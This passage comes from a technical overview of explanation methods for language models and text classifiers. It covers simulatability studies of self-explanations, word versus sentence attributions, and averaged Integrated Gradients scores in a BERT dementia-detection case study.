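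The researchers had interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then prompted the language model to refer to the same cues, such as coherence and personal detail. Naturally, readers found these explanations easier to follow. But their ratings are not evidence that the detector used those cues, and persuasiveness is a disadvantage if an explanation is wrong.

### When language models make the predictions

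Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, several 2026 studies use language models instead of people to predict a model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared word attributions with rationales that models write about their own answers. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

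The researchers put the attributions into words by inserting the highest-scoring sentence or token into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows the change in the percentage of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
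| Top sentence and its top tokens | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's rationale, written after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before its answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single tokens did not help the predictor, and top sentences helped more than rationales written after the answer. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its benefit came from information about the passage rather than the model. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy in predicting Llama's answers by 24.0 points, and in predicting the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In one successful prediction, the reasoning included the statement that the passage never mentions the "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the second question was when that office was founded.

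Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested self-explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In a typical pair, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease, and the second patient differs in one or two details. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, made the predictions. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

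(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the result is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. Mayne and colleagues measured 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Replacing each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer lowered the result by only 2 to 4 percentage points, such as from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. Self-explanations therefore contain some information specific to the model, but explanations from another model that gives the same answer provide most of the benefit. About 5% to 15% of the self-explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

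Explanations may help people much less than they help language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. When two language models made such predictions, explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. On questions that people also answered, the language models' predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor guide to what people would learn.

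Language models may hardly need explanations to predict a text classifier's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models as predictors on tasks such as sentiment and news topics, using LIME scores among other explanations. Half of each test set consisted of the classifier's errors, so always giving the true label would score 50%. Even without examples or explanations, the predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, presumably because the texts that were hard for the classifier were also hard for them. Explanations added little for three of the predictors but helped the fourth more.

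Replacing the class names with codes such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but creates another, because an explanation can then help people by revealing which class each code stands for. A dummy explanation that did only this beat all the concept-based explanations in the test, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works. Highlighted words could reveal the classes in the same way.

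### Pieces of words, words or sentences?

Models often split a word into several tokens, so a raw heatmap may highlight a fragment such as "ing". If the scores satisfy completeness, the analyst can add them up into one score per word or sentence. Gradient norms do not satisfy completeness, so their sum does not measure how much a word or sentence contributed to the prediction.

In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues argue that sentences are a better unit than words for explaining predictions on longer texts, because isolated words lose their context, many of them repeat each other, and a reader has to jump between scattered highlights. But the greater stability of their sentence scores depended on computing them by removing whole sentences. Sentence rankings made by adding up token scores often varied more between runs than the token rankings did.

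They also tested highlighted words and highlighted sentences with paid online annotators, collecting 2,150 responses on film reviews and 1,950 on Wikipedia articles that were either promotional or neutral. The annotators saw text either without highlights or with about 10% of it highlighted, as words or as sentences.

| Highlights | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
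| None | 87% | 62% |
| Words | 80% | 61% |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% |

People did better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words in both cases, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the reviews, people did best with no highlights.

The annotators had to give the true label, not predict the classifier's output. Zafar and colleagues consider the two tasks nearly equivalent because the classifier was almost always right. Because the classifier made so few errors, the experiment provides little evidence on whether highlights help people notice them. The evidence for the advantage of sentences is therefore stronger for GPT-5-mini than for people.

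### From single texts to a list of influential words

An analyst who wants a global explanation, like the word list that helped people edit hotel reviews, can average a word's scores over many texts. If word w occurs N times and aᵢ is its score at occurrence i, then

mean signed attribution = (1/N) Σ aᵢ

mean absolute attribution = (1/N) Σ |aᵢ|.

The signed mean shows which way a word usually pushes the prediction, and the absolute mean shows how strongly it pushes in either direction. They differ when a word's effect depends on context. In the toy model, the leave-one-out score of "good" is 2 alone and −1 after "not". If "good" occurs once alone and twice after "not", its signed mean is (2 − 1 − 1) / 3 = 0, which would hide it in a ranking by signed mean, but its absolute mean is (2 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1.33.

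Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, applied this to a BERT model that detects dementia from speech transcripts. In the test transcripts, 48 people described a drawing of children stealing cookies in a kitchen. The model was 83% accurate on average over five training runs. The researchers used Integrated Gradients to explain the model's predicted probability of dementia, and kept the 163 tokens that occurred at least ten times and in at least five transcripts on average.

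| Token | Mean signed attribution | Mean absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|
| "reach" | 0.254 | 0.337 |
| "cookies" | 0.113 | 0.298 |
| "lid" | −0.140 | 0.146 |
| "okay" | −0.518 | 0.578 |
| "uh" | −0.078 | 0.117 |

"Lid" almost always counted against dementia, while "cookies" sometimes counted for it and sometimes against it. Both measures also ignore frequency. "Uh" had a much smaller signed mean than "okay", but it occurred more than ten times as often, so its scores add up to a larger total.

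The highest-ranked tokens were mostly words for things in the drawing, conversational words such as "well" and transcription marks, rather than recognisable signs of dementia. The model may have learned the vocabulary of the task, a shortcut that a single heatmap might not have revealed. But the scores did badly in removal tests, and averaging them over many texts doesn't make them reliable. Masking the 20% of tokens with the highest positive scores lowered the predicted probability of dementia by less than 0.01, and masking 50% raised it by 0.03.

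Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde compared the signs Integrated Gradients gave 20 top tokens with those from a version of SHAP, which they ran on one of the five trained models. Only 11 matched, about what chance would produce. "Cookies" counted towards dementia according to Integrated Gradients and against it according to SHAP. SHAP also gave "reach" a positive sign and "reaching" a negative one. The researchers therefore warn against treating such words as clinical evidence. "Uh" counted against dementia in this model, although such hesitations can accompany cognitive impairment.
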